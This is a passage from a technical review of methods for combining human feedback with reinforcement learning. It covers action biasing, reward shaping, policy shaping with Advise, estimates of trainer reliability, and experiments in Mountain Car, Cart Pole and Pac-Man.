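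The formula also shows why Q augmentation doesn't need a weight that decreases over time when Q-values are stored in a table. If β and Ĥ are fixed, each update changes Q + βĤ by exactly as much as ordinary SARSA would change its own Q-value. Q augmentation is therefore equivalent to ordinary SARSA with βĤ added to its initial Q-values, which experience gradually overrides. Knox and Stone kept β constant for Q augmentation and reduced it for the other three techniques. Their tasks had continuous states, so the equivalence was only approximate.

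The argument also holds only if the model Ĥ is fixed, but Ĥ keeps changing while the trainer is still giving feedback. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed *dynamic potential-based advice*, which learns a potential from arbitrary advice while the agent trains. They claimed that the method left the best policy unchanged, with no correction needed, if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this was wrong, because the correction has to use the current potential, not the initial one.

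They demonstrated the error on a 2-by-2 grid, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent failed to settle on the best policy, and more random exploration did not help. Adding back the current potential fixed this. But with an adviser that rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice, because it had learned its Q-values with earlier versions of the potential and was adding back a later one. With consistently positive advice, this mismatch discouraged the moves the adviser recommended.

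### Eight techniques in Mountain Car

In their 2010 comparison, Knox and Stone used SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that also applies each correction to actions taken shortly before. They tested it on Mountain Car, which gives a reward of −1 for every step before the goal, so an agent that needs about 100 steps scores about −100. They used two recorded feedback models, one from a trainer near the middle of the 19 people in the earlier TAMER study and one from the best trainer.

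Each run lasted 500 episodes, and each condition had at least 30 runs. Knox and Stone measured final performance as the average reward over the last 100 episodes. For each technique with an adjustable setting, they tried four to six values, all powers of ten, and reported the best.

Besides the four techniques at the junction and the potential based on Ĥ, they tested three others:

- Giving the learner Ĥ's prediction as an additional input. This did worse than SARSA(λ) alone.
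- Starting the Q-values at a multiple of Ĥ, fitted on 100,000 random pairs of states and actions. This helped slightly, but did not consistently beat the better of two versions of SARSA(λ).
- Adding a fourth action that meant "do what the TAMER agent would do". This helped with the best trainer's model and did much worse with the average one.

Action biasing collected the most reward over the whole run with both feedback models, and control sharing came second. Action biasing also roughly tied for the best final performance. With the best trainer's model, only these two techniques collected more reward over the run than an agent that followed the model directly.

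Knox and Stone also checked whether SARSA(λ) would catch up with more practice. They ran it ten times for 1,000 episodes, and its better version averaged about −98.8 over the last 100. Almost all of the combinations that had beaten it after 500 episodes had scored better than this with half the practice. The feedback had therefore led to better policies as well as faster learning, at least within 1,000 episodes.

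### The effect of starting values

These results depended on the agent's initial Q-values. SARSA(λ) alone did best over 500 episodes when they started at 0. This is optimistic in a task where every step subtracts a point, and it makes the agent explore, because its estimates for the actions it tries fall below those for the actions it hasn't tried. Almost every combination with feedback did better when the values started at about −120, roughly the score of a reasonable policy.

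Knox and Stone found the reason by following the Q-values through the first episodes. Suppose the feedback steers the agent towards a good action whose true value is −100. If the Q-values start at 0, each try lowers the good action's Q-value, while the bad actions stay at 0 because the agent does not take them, so the feedback makes the recommended action look worse than the others. If the Q-values start at −120, each try raises the good action's Q-value, and the agent's own estimates soon agree with the feedback. A designer who adds feedback to an agent tuned to learn alone may therefore see poor results that have little to do with the feedback.

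### Four techniques on two tasks

In 2012 Knox and Stone tested the four successful techniques on Mountain Car again, and on Cart Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and gets +1 for every step the pole stays within a set range. One of the authors had trained the feedback model for Cart Pole. Runs lasted 500 episodes in Mountain Car and 150 in Cart Pole.

For full success, a technique had to meet four criteria: more reward than SARSA(λ) alone and more than the TAMER agent, both over the whole run and at its end. The results at each technique's best β were:

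| Technique | Mountain Car | Cart Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Met all four criteria | Met all four criteria |
| Control sharing | Met all four criteria | Met all four criteria |
| Q augmentation | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, and TAMER at the end of the run | Met all four, but significantly below action biasing and control sharing |
| Reward shaping | Beat SARSA(λ) on both measures, and TAMER at the end of the run | No significant difference from SARSA(λ) |

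A designer does not know the best β in advance, so Knox and Stone also varied it. They compared how each technique did at its worst value, how wide a range of values helped, and whether any values worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

For their live experiments, Knox and Stone chose weights near the top of each technique's effective range. For action biasing, these were 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in Cart Pole. Predicted feedback usually lay between −2 and 2, so a weight of 100 could add as much as 200 to an action's value in Mountain Car, where a good episode earns a total reward of about −100. At first, such an agent does almost exactly what the feedback model recommends. If the weight β were multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, as in the earlier study, it would take 228 episodes to fall from 100 to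 below 1.

Knox and Stone concluded that a technique did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it affected the update. Q augmentation does both, and its performance fell in between. The result was unfavorable to reward shaping, the method other researchers most often proposed for combining human feedback with reinforcement learning. Reward shaping is usually meant to guide exploration, but it does so only indirectly, by changing the values the agent learns. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly and let the agent learn accurate values from its own experience.

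### How far ahead to count human feedback

Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) explain the difference between reward shaping and action biasing more precisely in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*. Under reward shaping, the learned Q-value is the sum of future environment reward and future human feedback, both discounted by the same factor, γ. If the feedback had its own discount factor, set to zero, only the feedback for the present action would count, and the sum would become Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a), which is the rule for action biasing. The two techniques are therefore the ends of a range of discount factors for human feedback, from 0 for action biasing to γ for reward shaping.

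In the earlier loop, a bonus of 1 point a step is worth 10 when the discount factor for feedback is 0.9, and 1 when it is 0. The loop is worth more than the goal, which is worth 8, only if the factor is above 0.875. A lower factor reduces the risk of looping but doesn't remove it, because a large β can still keep an agent with action biasing in a loop. However, looping earns no environment reward, so under SARSA the Q-values of the looping moves fall, and the advantage in Q-value of moving towards the goal grows.

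Knox and colleagues tested reward shaping and action biasing with live trainers. Two of them each trained agents for ten episodes at a time, in 120 sessions divided equally between the techniques, and the agents learned for 500 episodes in all. Both techniques improved performance when training began. Within 50 episodes after training ended, the agents with reward shaping got much worse and took about another 100 episodes to recover, while those with action biasing kept their improvement. Average scores ranged from −98 to −104 across conditions with action biasing, compared with −131 to −162 with reward shaping.

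The delay supports the explanation. The damage appeared after the update rule had had time to pass predicted feedback back from one state to another. If reward shaping had simply led the agents to bad actions, they should have done badly while the trainer was present. Knox and colleagues concluded that the agent should not add up human feedback over the future as it does environment reward. The weights may have made the problem worse. Reward shaping started with a weight of up to 10, in a task with no discounting. Any step with predicted feedback above 0.1 could then gain more than its 1-point penalty, and repeating a loop of such steps would bring unlimited reward.

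Some of the feedback models were so flawed that an agent following them alone would have circled forever from certain starting positions. With action biasing, agents using these models scored between −99 and −103, almost the same as agents using sound ones. The environment reward corrected the flaws, while the agents still benefited from the rest of the model.

### Fading the feedback out

The correction works only if the influence of the feedback declines. Behboudian and colleagues built this into *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES). The agent learns its Q-values from the environment reward alone. It learns a second set of values from the advice and adds these to the Q-values only when choosing an action. The weight on the advice falls linearly from 1 to 0 over C episodes. After that the advice has no effect, so the agent can still reach the best policy even if the advice was bad.

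PIES differs from action biasing in that its second set of values adds up future advice, while action biasing uses only the predicted feedback for the present action. This need not conflict with the conclusion of Knox and colleagues, because PIES keeps the advice out of the agent's Q-values, and the advisers in its tests were programs that followed fixed rules, not people whose standards changed. PIES learned faster than SARSA with good advice on a 20 by 20 grid and on Cart Pole, and it still found the best policy with bad advice on the 2 by 2 grid.

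Having to choose C is a weakness. On the small grid, the best value was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Behboudian and colleagues could choose accordingly because they had written the advice, but a designer usually does not know the quality of a real trainer's advice beforehand. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism, that with a fixed schedule an agent can waste samples on bad advice and make too little use of good advice.

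Fading out a potential-based reward needs extra care. Suppose its weight drops from 1 to 0.5 while the agent is in state B of the earlier example. Moving from A to B earned 9 points, but moving back now costs only 0.5 × 10 = 5, or 4.5 after discounting. The round trip earns 4.5 points. To keep the guarantee, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the weight w must be part of the potential:

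F = γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s)

Here w is the weight when the agent leaves the old state, and w′ is the weight when it arrives in the new one. The agent then receives 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 for the first move, and again nothing in total for the round trip.

### How far the ranking applies

The case for action biasing over reward shaping is fairly strong within the experiments. The evidence comes from two tasks and from both recorded and live feedback, and the theory explains the pattern. The weight on human feedback declined for both techniques in each experiment, so a difference in schedule does not explain the result. The ranking of Q augmentation is less certain because its weight stayed constant. None of the four worst techniques in the 2010 study had a declining weight either, so those results cannot separate the effect of where the feedback entered from the effect of reducing its weight over time.

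The tasks were also very small. Mountain Car has three actions and a state of two numbers, position and velocity, while Cart Pole has two actions and a state of four numbers. The experiments with finished feedback models used recordings from two people for Mountain Car and one for Cart Pole. The live trainers in 2011 were researchers who knew the task well. Knox and Stone mention one larger test, in which Mohan Sridharan found that action biasing improved learning in a simulated soccer game where three players keep the ball from two, but that test did not compare all four techniques.

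Every direct comparison used SARSA(λ), and Q-learning would update differently after actions prompted by the feedback. Knox and Stone saw no reason to expect different results with other methods that learn Q-values, but they had not tested any.

An agent that adjusts its policy directly, as COACH does, has no Q(s,a) to which action biasing could add the feedback. Reward shaping is easier to apply to such an agent because it does not need Q-values. Control sharing could also work in principle, since it only needs a second source of actions, but an algorithm that assumes its data come from its own policy would have to correct for the actions from that source.

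Deep reinforcement learning agents often reuse old data, which causes another problem for reward shaping because stored rewards that include human feedback become outdated whenever the feedback model changes. The designer can recompute them, but the agent then has to learn from rewards that change during training. Action biasing avoids this problem because the stored rewards come only from the environment.

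### How recent work classifies the methods

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts methods by whether they add to the task's reward, replace it, redistribute or relabel it, or leave it unchanged and guide the agent in some other way. Only additive methods count as reward shaping, and only they can directly use the guarantee for potential-based shaping. TAMER replaces the reward with predicted feedback. COACH leaves the reward unchanged, as does policy shaping, which treats feedback as evidence about the best action.

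By these definitions, reward shaping with Ĥ is additive, while action biasing and control sharing guide the agent without changing its reward. The paper puts PIES in the same class as COACH, which supports this reading. Q augmentation is a borderline case. Its formula doesn't change the reward, but it is equivalent to look-ahead advice, which adds a potential-based reward and then corrects for it when the agent chooses an action.

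The paper counts 21 entries for additive methods that change during training, and none of them changes in response to live human feedback. This is partly due to the paper's selection of methods, which it does not present as exhaustive. Thomaz and Breazeal's 2006 agent, for example, added live human rewards to its task reward.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change which policy is best, but the guarantee does not cover how quickly an agent finds that policy. The paper cites 2023 work that identified settings where this kind of shaping substantially impaired performance. It also describes 2025 experiments in which adding a constant to every potential improved learning in deep networks, although in theory this does not change which policy is best.

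## Deciding how far to trust the feedback

The definition of the combination weight β does not account for how often the trainer is right, yet even a small proportion of bad advice did considerable harm in the simulations of *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019). The study limited the harm with a setting called *learner obedience*, which lets the agent ignore some advice, but a designer still has to choose what level of obedience to set.

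Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, replaces β with a quantity that a designer could in principle measure, the feedback consistency C. C is the probability that a comment agrees with the best policy. Their algorithm, Advise, treats every "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best, and C sets how strong that evidence is.

### From labels to a probability

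Suppose a trainer has commented several times on action a in state s. If a is the best action, each comment is "right" with probability C and "wrong" with probability 1 − C. If a is not the best action, the two probabilities swap. Advise starts from even odds. After m "right" labels and n "wrong" ones, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(a is best) = C^m (1−C)^n / [ C^m (1−C)^n + (1−C)^m C^n ]

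One "right" and one "wrong" cancel, because together they multiply every term by C(1−C). Only the difference Δ = m − n matters, and the formula shortens to

P(a is best) = C^Δ / [ C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ ]

If an action has received two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones and C = 0.8, the probability that the action is optimal is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. With C = 0.55, it is only 0.60. At C = 0.5 the trainer is guessing, and the probability stays at one half no matter how many labels the trainer gives. If C is below 0.5, a "right" label lowers the probability.

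The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Each net "right" label multiplies the odds by C/(1−C), which is 4 at C = 0.8 and about 1.2 at C = 0.55. About seven net labels from the less reliable trainer therefore equal one from the more reliable one.

For states with several actions, Griffith and colleagues add the assumption that exactly one action is best, so praise for one action is also evidence against the others. The probabilities that follow from the feedback, π_F, are then

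π_F(s,a) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) × (1−C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

This amounts to giving each action the weight [C/(1−C)]^Δ and scaling the weights so they add up to 1. If Pac-Man has two net "right" labels for moving right and none for its other three moves, the weights at C = 0.8 are 16, 1, 1 and 1, and the probability of moving right is 0.84.

### Multiplying by the agent's own estimate

The agent also has its own evidence, from the environment reward. An ordinary Q-value is a single number and does not show how much experience lies behind it. Griffith and colleagues therefore used *Bayesian Q-learning* (BQL), which keeps a bell curve for each Q-value and narrows the curve as experience accumulates. The agent draws a random value from every action's curve, notes which action came out highest, and repeats this many times. The share of draws that an action wins is the agent's own probability,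 π_R, that the action is best. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales:

π(s,a) ∝ π_R(s,a) × π_F(s,a)

Suppose a state has two actions and the agent's own estimate gives the praised action a probability of only 0.3. At C = 0.8, the products are 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.28 and 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.04, which normalize to a probability of 0.87 for the praised action, reversing the agent's preference. At C = 0.55, the same two labels raise its probability only to 0.39, so the agent still prefers the other action.

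This calculation needs no schedule for fading the feedback out. As the bell curves narrow, π_R moves towards 0 or 1 and outweighs a fixed number of labels. For example, if the agent's own estimate for the praised action has fallen to 0.01, two labels at C = 0.8 raise it only to 0.14.

One reviewer of the 2013 paper objected that multiplying the two sets of probabilities gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the probabilities already reflect reliability, since an unreliable trainer produces nearly equal probabilities for all actions, and multiplying by these changes almost nothing. The reply is correct as long as both sets of probabilities are accurate. BQL's were slightly inaccurate because it becomes certain too quickly, and the researchers had to correct for this with an exploration setting tuned by hand for each game.

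### Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on the small Pac-Man game and on Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road on a 4 by 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The frog earns 500 points for crossing, loses 500 for hitting a car or the water, and loses 1 for each step. A person marked the best action in every state in advance, and a program then used these labels to give feedback with a chosen likelihood L and consistency C. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one, so that the game fitted the assumption of a single best action.

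The experiments compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, all added to BQL, over 500 runs of 300 episodes each. The table shows how much each method's total reward differed from that of BQL without feedback, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward. Negative scores mean the method did worse than BQL without feedback.

| Setting | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
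|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
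| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The published table prints the L and C values for reduced consistency and reduced frequency the other way round. Its scores almost certainly match the condition names, not the printed values. The paper's text and learning curves define reduced consistency as L = 1, C = 0.55, and the text attributes the very bad Pac-Man scores to reduced consistency. The text also describes action biasing and reward shaping as comparable to Advise in two of the three non-ideal cases plotted, which is true only if the scores match the names.

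Advise scored highest in six of the eight comparisons. Action biasing clearly beat it once, in Pac-Man with moderate feedback, and the difference in Frogger with reduced consistency was smaller than the spread between runs. More notably, Advise never did noticeably worse than an agent without feedback. When the trainer was right 55 percent of the time, control sharing kept using the trainer's labels to choose actions, although they were little better than chance.

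The comparison favours Advise in the non-ideal cases because Advise received the true value of C each time, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues argue that knowing C would not have helped them choose settings for the other methods, and they ran further tests to support this.

### Settings that depend on the game

Action biasing has to convert a "right" into a number of points. In Pac-Man, when a "right" was worth 1,000 points, the agent did better than one without feedback if C was 0.8, but far worse if C was 0.55. At 0.55 the best value was 0, which means ignoring the trainer. The best value therefore depends on C, but no formula connects them.

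The other methods also need a rule for how long feedback keeps its influence. Griffith and colleagues raised the weight by 1 whenever a label arrived and lowered it by 0.001 at each step without one. They then enlarged Frogger to a 6 by 6 grid with four cars and 33,360 states, without changing the settings. Over 160 runs of 50,000 episodes with moderate feedback, Advise still learned faster than BQL alone. The other three methods had almost no effect because their weights faded long before the agent had learned the larger game.

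Advise adds one parameter, C, which is the assumed consistency of the trainer's feedback. When the true consistency was 0.8 and half of all steps received a label, assuming 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit. Assuming 1.0 did better than the correct 0.8 in both games, and Griffith and colleagues recommend slightly overestimating C. That advice seems risky outside these tests. An agent that treats the trainer as infallible will drop the best action after one mistaken "wrong", and if it then stops taking that action, no later label can correct the mistake. Griffith and colleagues also warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

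### People who approve of more than one good move

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the method with 26 volunteers. They all watched the same five-minute videos of Pac-Man on two boards and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused after each move, which largely removed the problem of delayed reactions. A Q-learning agent then played 1,000 games using the collected labels, with C assumed to be 0.7 for every volunteer.

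For comparison, a simulated teacher judged the same moves. It had learned one policy that always won, and it marked any departure from that policy as bad. The scores are averages over the 1,000 games:

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Human teachers | 462 | 413 |

Human labels improved the score twice as much as the simulated teacher did on the first board and three times as much on the second, although the researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do better. Cederborg and colleagues found that the simulated teacher had rejected good moves only because they belonged to a different winning strategy, while the volunteers accepted several strategies. The difference therefore reflects the weakness of that simulated teacher as much as the strength of people. The reported margins of error are also too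 small, since they were calculated as if the 780 training runs were independent, although only 26 people supplied the labels.

Cederborg and colleagues dropped the assumption of one best action and applied the shorter formula, C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ], to each action separately, which weakens the effect of every label. Two net "right" labels at C = 0.8 give the praised action a weight of 0.94, but an action without labels keeps a weight of 0.5, so the ratio between them is 1.9 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. In the example with two actions, the combined probability would be 0.45 instead of 0.87.

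Griffith and colleagues defended the stronger formula in their reply to reviewers, arguing that it makes each label more informative. A trainer who praises several good actions will still raise all of them above the bad ones, only more slowly. This suggests that the formula does less damage than a trainer who punishes every good action except one.

The volunteers stayed silent on about 30 percent of moves. Advise ignores silence, but counting it as "good" improved learning on both boards. It even helped when the instructions said that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism. Telling the volunteers that silence meant approval made their labels less useful, with scores of 447 and 371. Cederborg and colleagues treat these findings cautiously because the moves in the videos were better than random ones. Labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad", so some of the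 benefit of counting silence as "good" did not depend on what the volunteers meant.

### Learning how reliable each trainer is

A designer rarely knows C beforehand, and it varies between trainers. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) proposed estimating C for each trainer during learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) tested the idea in Pac-Man.

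Each additional trainer multiplies the odds that an action is right by another factor. Suppose a trainer with C = 0.8 has given an action two net "right" labels, and trainers with C = 0.6 and C = 0.2 have each called it wrong once. The odds change by a factor of 16 × 0.67 × 4, or about 43. The last factor is above 1 because the trainer with C = 0.2 is usually wrong, so that trainer's "wrong" label is evidence that the action is right.

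To estimate a trainer's C, the agent starts from its current probability P that the action is best and computes

C = (P × number of "right" labels + (1 − P) × number of "wrong" labels) / total number of labels

If the trainer has said "right" three times and "wrong" once, and P is 0.9, the estimate of C is 0.7. If P is 0.1, the same labels give 0.3. The new C changes how the agent interprets the labels, which changes P, so the agent repeats both steps until the two values settle. It then averages the estimates of C over the states it visits, giving more weight to states with many labels.

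The agent needs some experience of the environment reward to judge whether the trainer is reliable. In a task with two actions per state, it cannot use labels alone to distinguish a trainer who is right 80 percent of the time from one who is wrong 80 percent of the time, because the labels fit equally well if the best and worst actions are swapped. The agent's estimate of C, the probability that a label is correct, therefore starts at 0.5, which gives the trainer no influence until the agent has that experience.

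Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers with C spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9, each commenting on a fifth of the steps. Over 200 runs of 2,000 episodes, the average estimates of C converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than plain Q-learning or an agent that assumed C = 0.8 for everyone. In tests with one trainer, a trainer with a C of 0.2 helped about as much as one with a C of 0.8, but wrongly assuming 0.8 severely harmed learning.

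These experiments used ordinary Q-learning, in which the agent picks actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), and τ sets how random its choices are. Multiplying that probability by [C/(1−C)]^Δ is equivalent to adding τ × Δ × ln[C/(1−C)] to the Q-value, so policy shaping becomes a form of action biasing whose weight comes from C. With the study's τ of 1.5 and C = 0.8, one net label is worth about 2 points, in a game where a win is worth 500. τ therefore also affects how much the labels count, and the agent's probabilities no longer show how much experience it has.

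In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) estimate how uncertain the agent is about each action by putting a bell curve around its Q-value. The curve's width shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, and the agent asks for feedback on the actions it is least sure about. The paper also replaces the single estimate of each trainer's C with a probability distribution, so that a handful of labels cannot make the agent overconfident about a trainer.

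In Pac-Man, agents that estimated C did well whether the true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. But the best result came from an agent that correctly assumed a value of 0.8, so a designer who knows C should use it. Erskine and colleagues also tested a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent doses insulin and receives feedback from four simulated trainers whose C ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. During training, a virtual adult spent 88.6 percent of the time in the healthy glucose range, compared with 60.6 percent without feedback. For a virtual child, the figures were 54.4 and 36.7 percent. When the agent asked about randomly chosen actions, the adult spent 80.4 percent of the time in range and the child 49.5 percent, so most of the gain came from having any feedback at all. The method stores its values in a table, and it has not yet been tested with feedback from people.

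### When no state occurs twice

Counting labels works only if the agent returns to the same state, which a robot arm with continuous joint angles almost never does. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz introduced Deep Policy Shaping, which replaces the count with a neural network that estimates the probability y that each action is good. Each action has its own output, so the network can rate several actions as good at once.

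The consistency C enters through the training rule. If an action is good with probability y, the trainer will say "right" with probability

C × y + (1 − C) × (1 − y)

and training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Suppose the network gives an action a 1 percent chance of being good and the trainer calls it right. Standard training assumes perfect labels, so it assigns that label a probability of 0.01, and the penalty, −ln 0.01, is 4.6. With C = 0.8 the label has a probability of about 0.21 and the penalty is 1.6. A single contradictory label therefore pulls the network much less.

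Wei and colleagues tested this on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to touch a target. They compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and with DQN-TAMER, which also learns from feedback but does not model its reliability. A simulated teacher stopped giving feedback after 10,000 steps. Because a designer working with real people can seldom afford to tune a method, the researchers averaged over 100 random settings. The scores are total areas under the reward curve, in millions:

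| Correct labels | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER | DQN without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
| 75% | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 13.3 | 12.7 | 13.5 |

When all the labels were correct, Deep Policy Shaping did significantly better than both DQN-TAMER and the DQN. When 75 percent were correct, its lead was not significant. At 60 percent, neither Deep Policy Shaping nor DQN-TAMER beat the DQN, although only DQN-TAMER was significantly worse. Most of the advantage seen in the table-based experiments disappeared, even though Wei and colleagues gave the method the true C. They also had to use a fading schedule again. Because the network can overfit wrong labels, they gradually forced its outputs towards 0.5, at a speed they had to choose.

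Reacher normally allows any amount of force, so the researchers had to reduce it to five actions to give each one an output. In *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Sheidlower, Short and Moore handle continuous actions directly with an algorithm called CAIR. In two simulated robot tasks, it learned from binary feedback and outperformed leading reinforcement learning algorithms early in training.

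### Mistakes that repeat

The tests of Advise, the reliability estimates and Deep Policy Shaping used simulated teachers that made mistakes at random, as the mathematics assumes. If C is above 0.5 and labels are independent, correct labels eventually outnumber wrong ones for every action the agent keeps trying. But real mistakes often have a persistent cause. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges a move once is likely to misjudge it again.

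Repetition makes Advise far too confident. Suppose a trainer with C = 0.8 wrongly believes that a corridor is safe and says "right" five times. Advise multiplies the odds in favor of going right by 4 each time, or by 1,024 in total. But the trainer has made only one mistake, and the four repetitions add no information, so a single factor of 4 would have been appropriate. The same problem arises when several trainers share a misconception. If ten people misread the instructions in the same way, Advise treats their feedback as ten independent pieces of evidence.

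Late reactions also cause systematic errors, which Griffith and colleagues left for future work. A designer would therefore first have to add something like TAMER's delay distribution.

One remedy is to identify the specific actions a trainer gets wrong. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz proposed an algorithm for imperfect critics, which can be people or sensors, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) describes the approach as estimating which combinations of state and action receive incorrect feedback. This suits a trainer with one firm misconception much better than lowering C, which also discounts everything the trainer gets right.

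### Reliability that changes with the situation

Using a single C also assumes that a trainer is equally reliable in every state. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for groups of states, which could reveal a trainer who is unreliable only in certain situations. However, each estimate would then use fewer labels.

Another option is to ask. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, let advisers attach uncertainty to each piece of advice. Their example is a vehicle crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, where an adviser may know the nearby tiles well and the distant ones poorly. Each opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and it becomes a probability by the rule

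probability = belief + prior probability × uncertainty

A belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.3 and a prior of 0.25 give a result of 0.675. An adviser who knows nothing leaves the prior unchanged. Dagenais and David found that even uncertain human guidance substantially improved learning. But the method depends on advisers judging their own uncertainty accurately. A confident adviser can be consistently wrong, and Griffith and colleagues explicitly separate consistency from confidence.

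The algorithm in Scherf (2022) relies less on self-report. It computes trust separately for each state from three indicators: whether the person's advice is consistent, whether it looks good in retrospect, and whether behaviour such as response time and facial movement suggests uncertainty.

Changes over time are harder to handle. Advise would treat some of the ratings in MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog experiment as errors, although the trainers were reacting sensibly to the dog's progress. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) compared feedback from 50 people on three games and found that they rated nearly identical situations very differently at different moments. The situations came from the same stretch of play, so the agent's progress is less likely to explain the difference. Both studies collected graded ratings instead of "right" and "wrong", so they do not yield a value of C, but they make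 a constant C implausible.

A reviewer of the 2013 paper described a case in which a trainer creates this problem deliberately. To teach a rat to pull a chain, the trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues answered that the early labels would steer exploration and that the agent's own values would take over once the feedback stopped. But Advise keeps every label in its count, so after ten "right" labels for approaching, the trainer must give ten "wrong" ones to return to neutral. Giving no label leaves the count unchanged.

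Yamagata and colleagues' estimator gives older evidence slightly less weight, so its value of C can change as a trainer tires. The agent then applies the new C to all of that trainer's labels, including those given before the trainer tired. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) suggest that the agent also infer what kind of feedback a trainer is giving, so it can tell a change in teaching strategy from a decline in accuracy.

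## How much human input to collect

A trainer's accuracy determines how useful each comment is, but the designer still has to decide how many to collect. Studies measure human input in button presses, the share of steps with a comment, minutes of attention or whole games, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

### One session in six units

Suppose a trainer watches ten games of the small Pac-Man, each lasting 20 moves, with two seconds between moves. The trainer presses a button 50 times, and ten of those presses repeat an earlier judgement of the same move in the same state. The agent then continues alone until it has played 30,000 games of the same length.

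| Unit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Button presses | 50 |
| Different moves judged | 40 |
| Share of the steps the trainer watched | 25% |
| Share of all steps in the run | 0.008% |
| Time spent watching | just under 7 minutes |
| Games watched | 10 |

The feedback likelihood L is either 0.25 or about 0.00008, depending on which steps the researcher counts. Commenting on even 1 percent of steps can be a lot of work, taking as many as 4,000 comments in a run of 2,000 Cart-Pole episodes with up to 200 steps each.

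The interface also affects the count. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), researchers who knew the task gave 400 labels in 12 sessions of 90 seconds, or one label every 2.7 seconds. In *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues had 50 people each rate an agent for ten minutes by hovering a mouse over a scale. This produced a rating at every step, so L was 1 and there were no presses to count.

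Human input can also be measured in bits of information. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* points out that naming one of n actions conveys log₂(n) bits, or 2 bits for Pac-Man's four moves, while "right" or "wrong" conveys 1 bit. These figures are upper limits, and an inaccurate trainer conveys less.

### Four methods at different values of L and C

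Yu and colleagues varied the amount and accuracy of feedback together in the small Pac-Man game and in Cart-Pole. Their Cart-Pole agent also lost a point when the pole fell. The simulated teacher used a policy that Q-learning had already found to name the best action. That action received +10, and every other action received −10.

Action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping and Q augmentation each used these numbers differently, and a fifth, adaptive algorithm switched among the four. The combination weight β started at 1 and fell evenly to 0 over a run of 30,000 episodes in Pac-Man or 2,000 in Cart-Pole. The results are averages over 20 runs.

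| Game | L | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1 | 0.55 | Adaptive algorithm slightly ahead of action biasing and control sharing; the other two no better than Q-learning |
| Pac-Man | 0.01 | 0.8 | Very small differences between methods |
| Pac-Man | 0.1 | 0.8 | Adaptive algorithm learned fastest |
| Cart-Pole | 0.01 | 0.8 | All methods learned faster than Q-learning |
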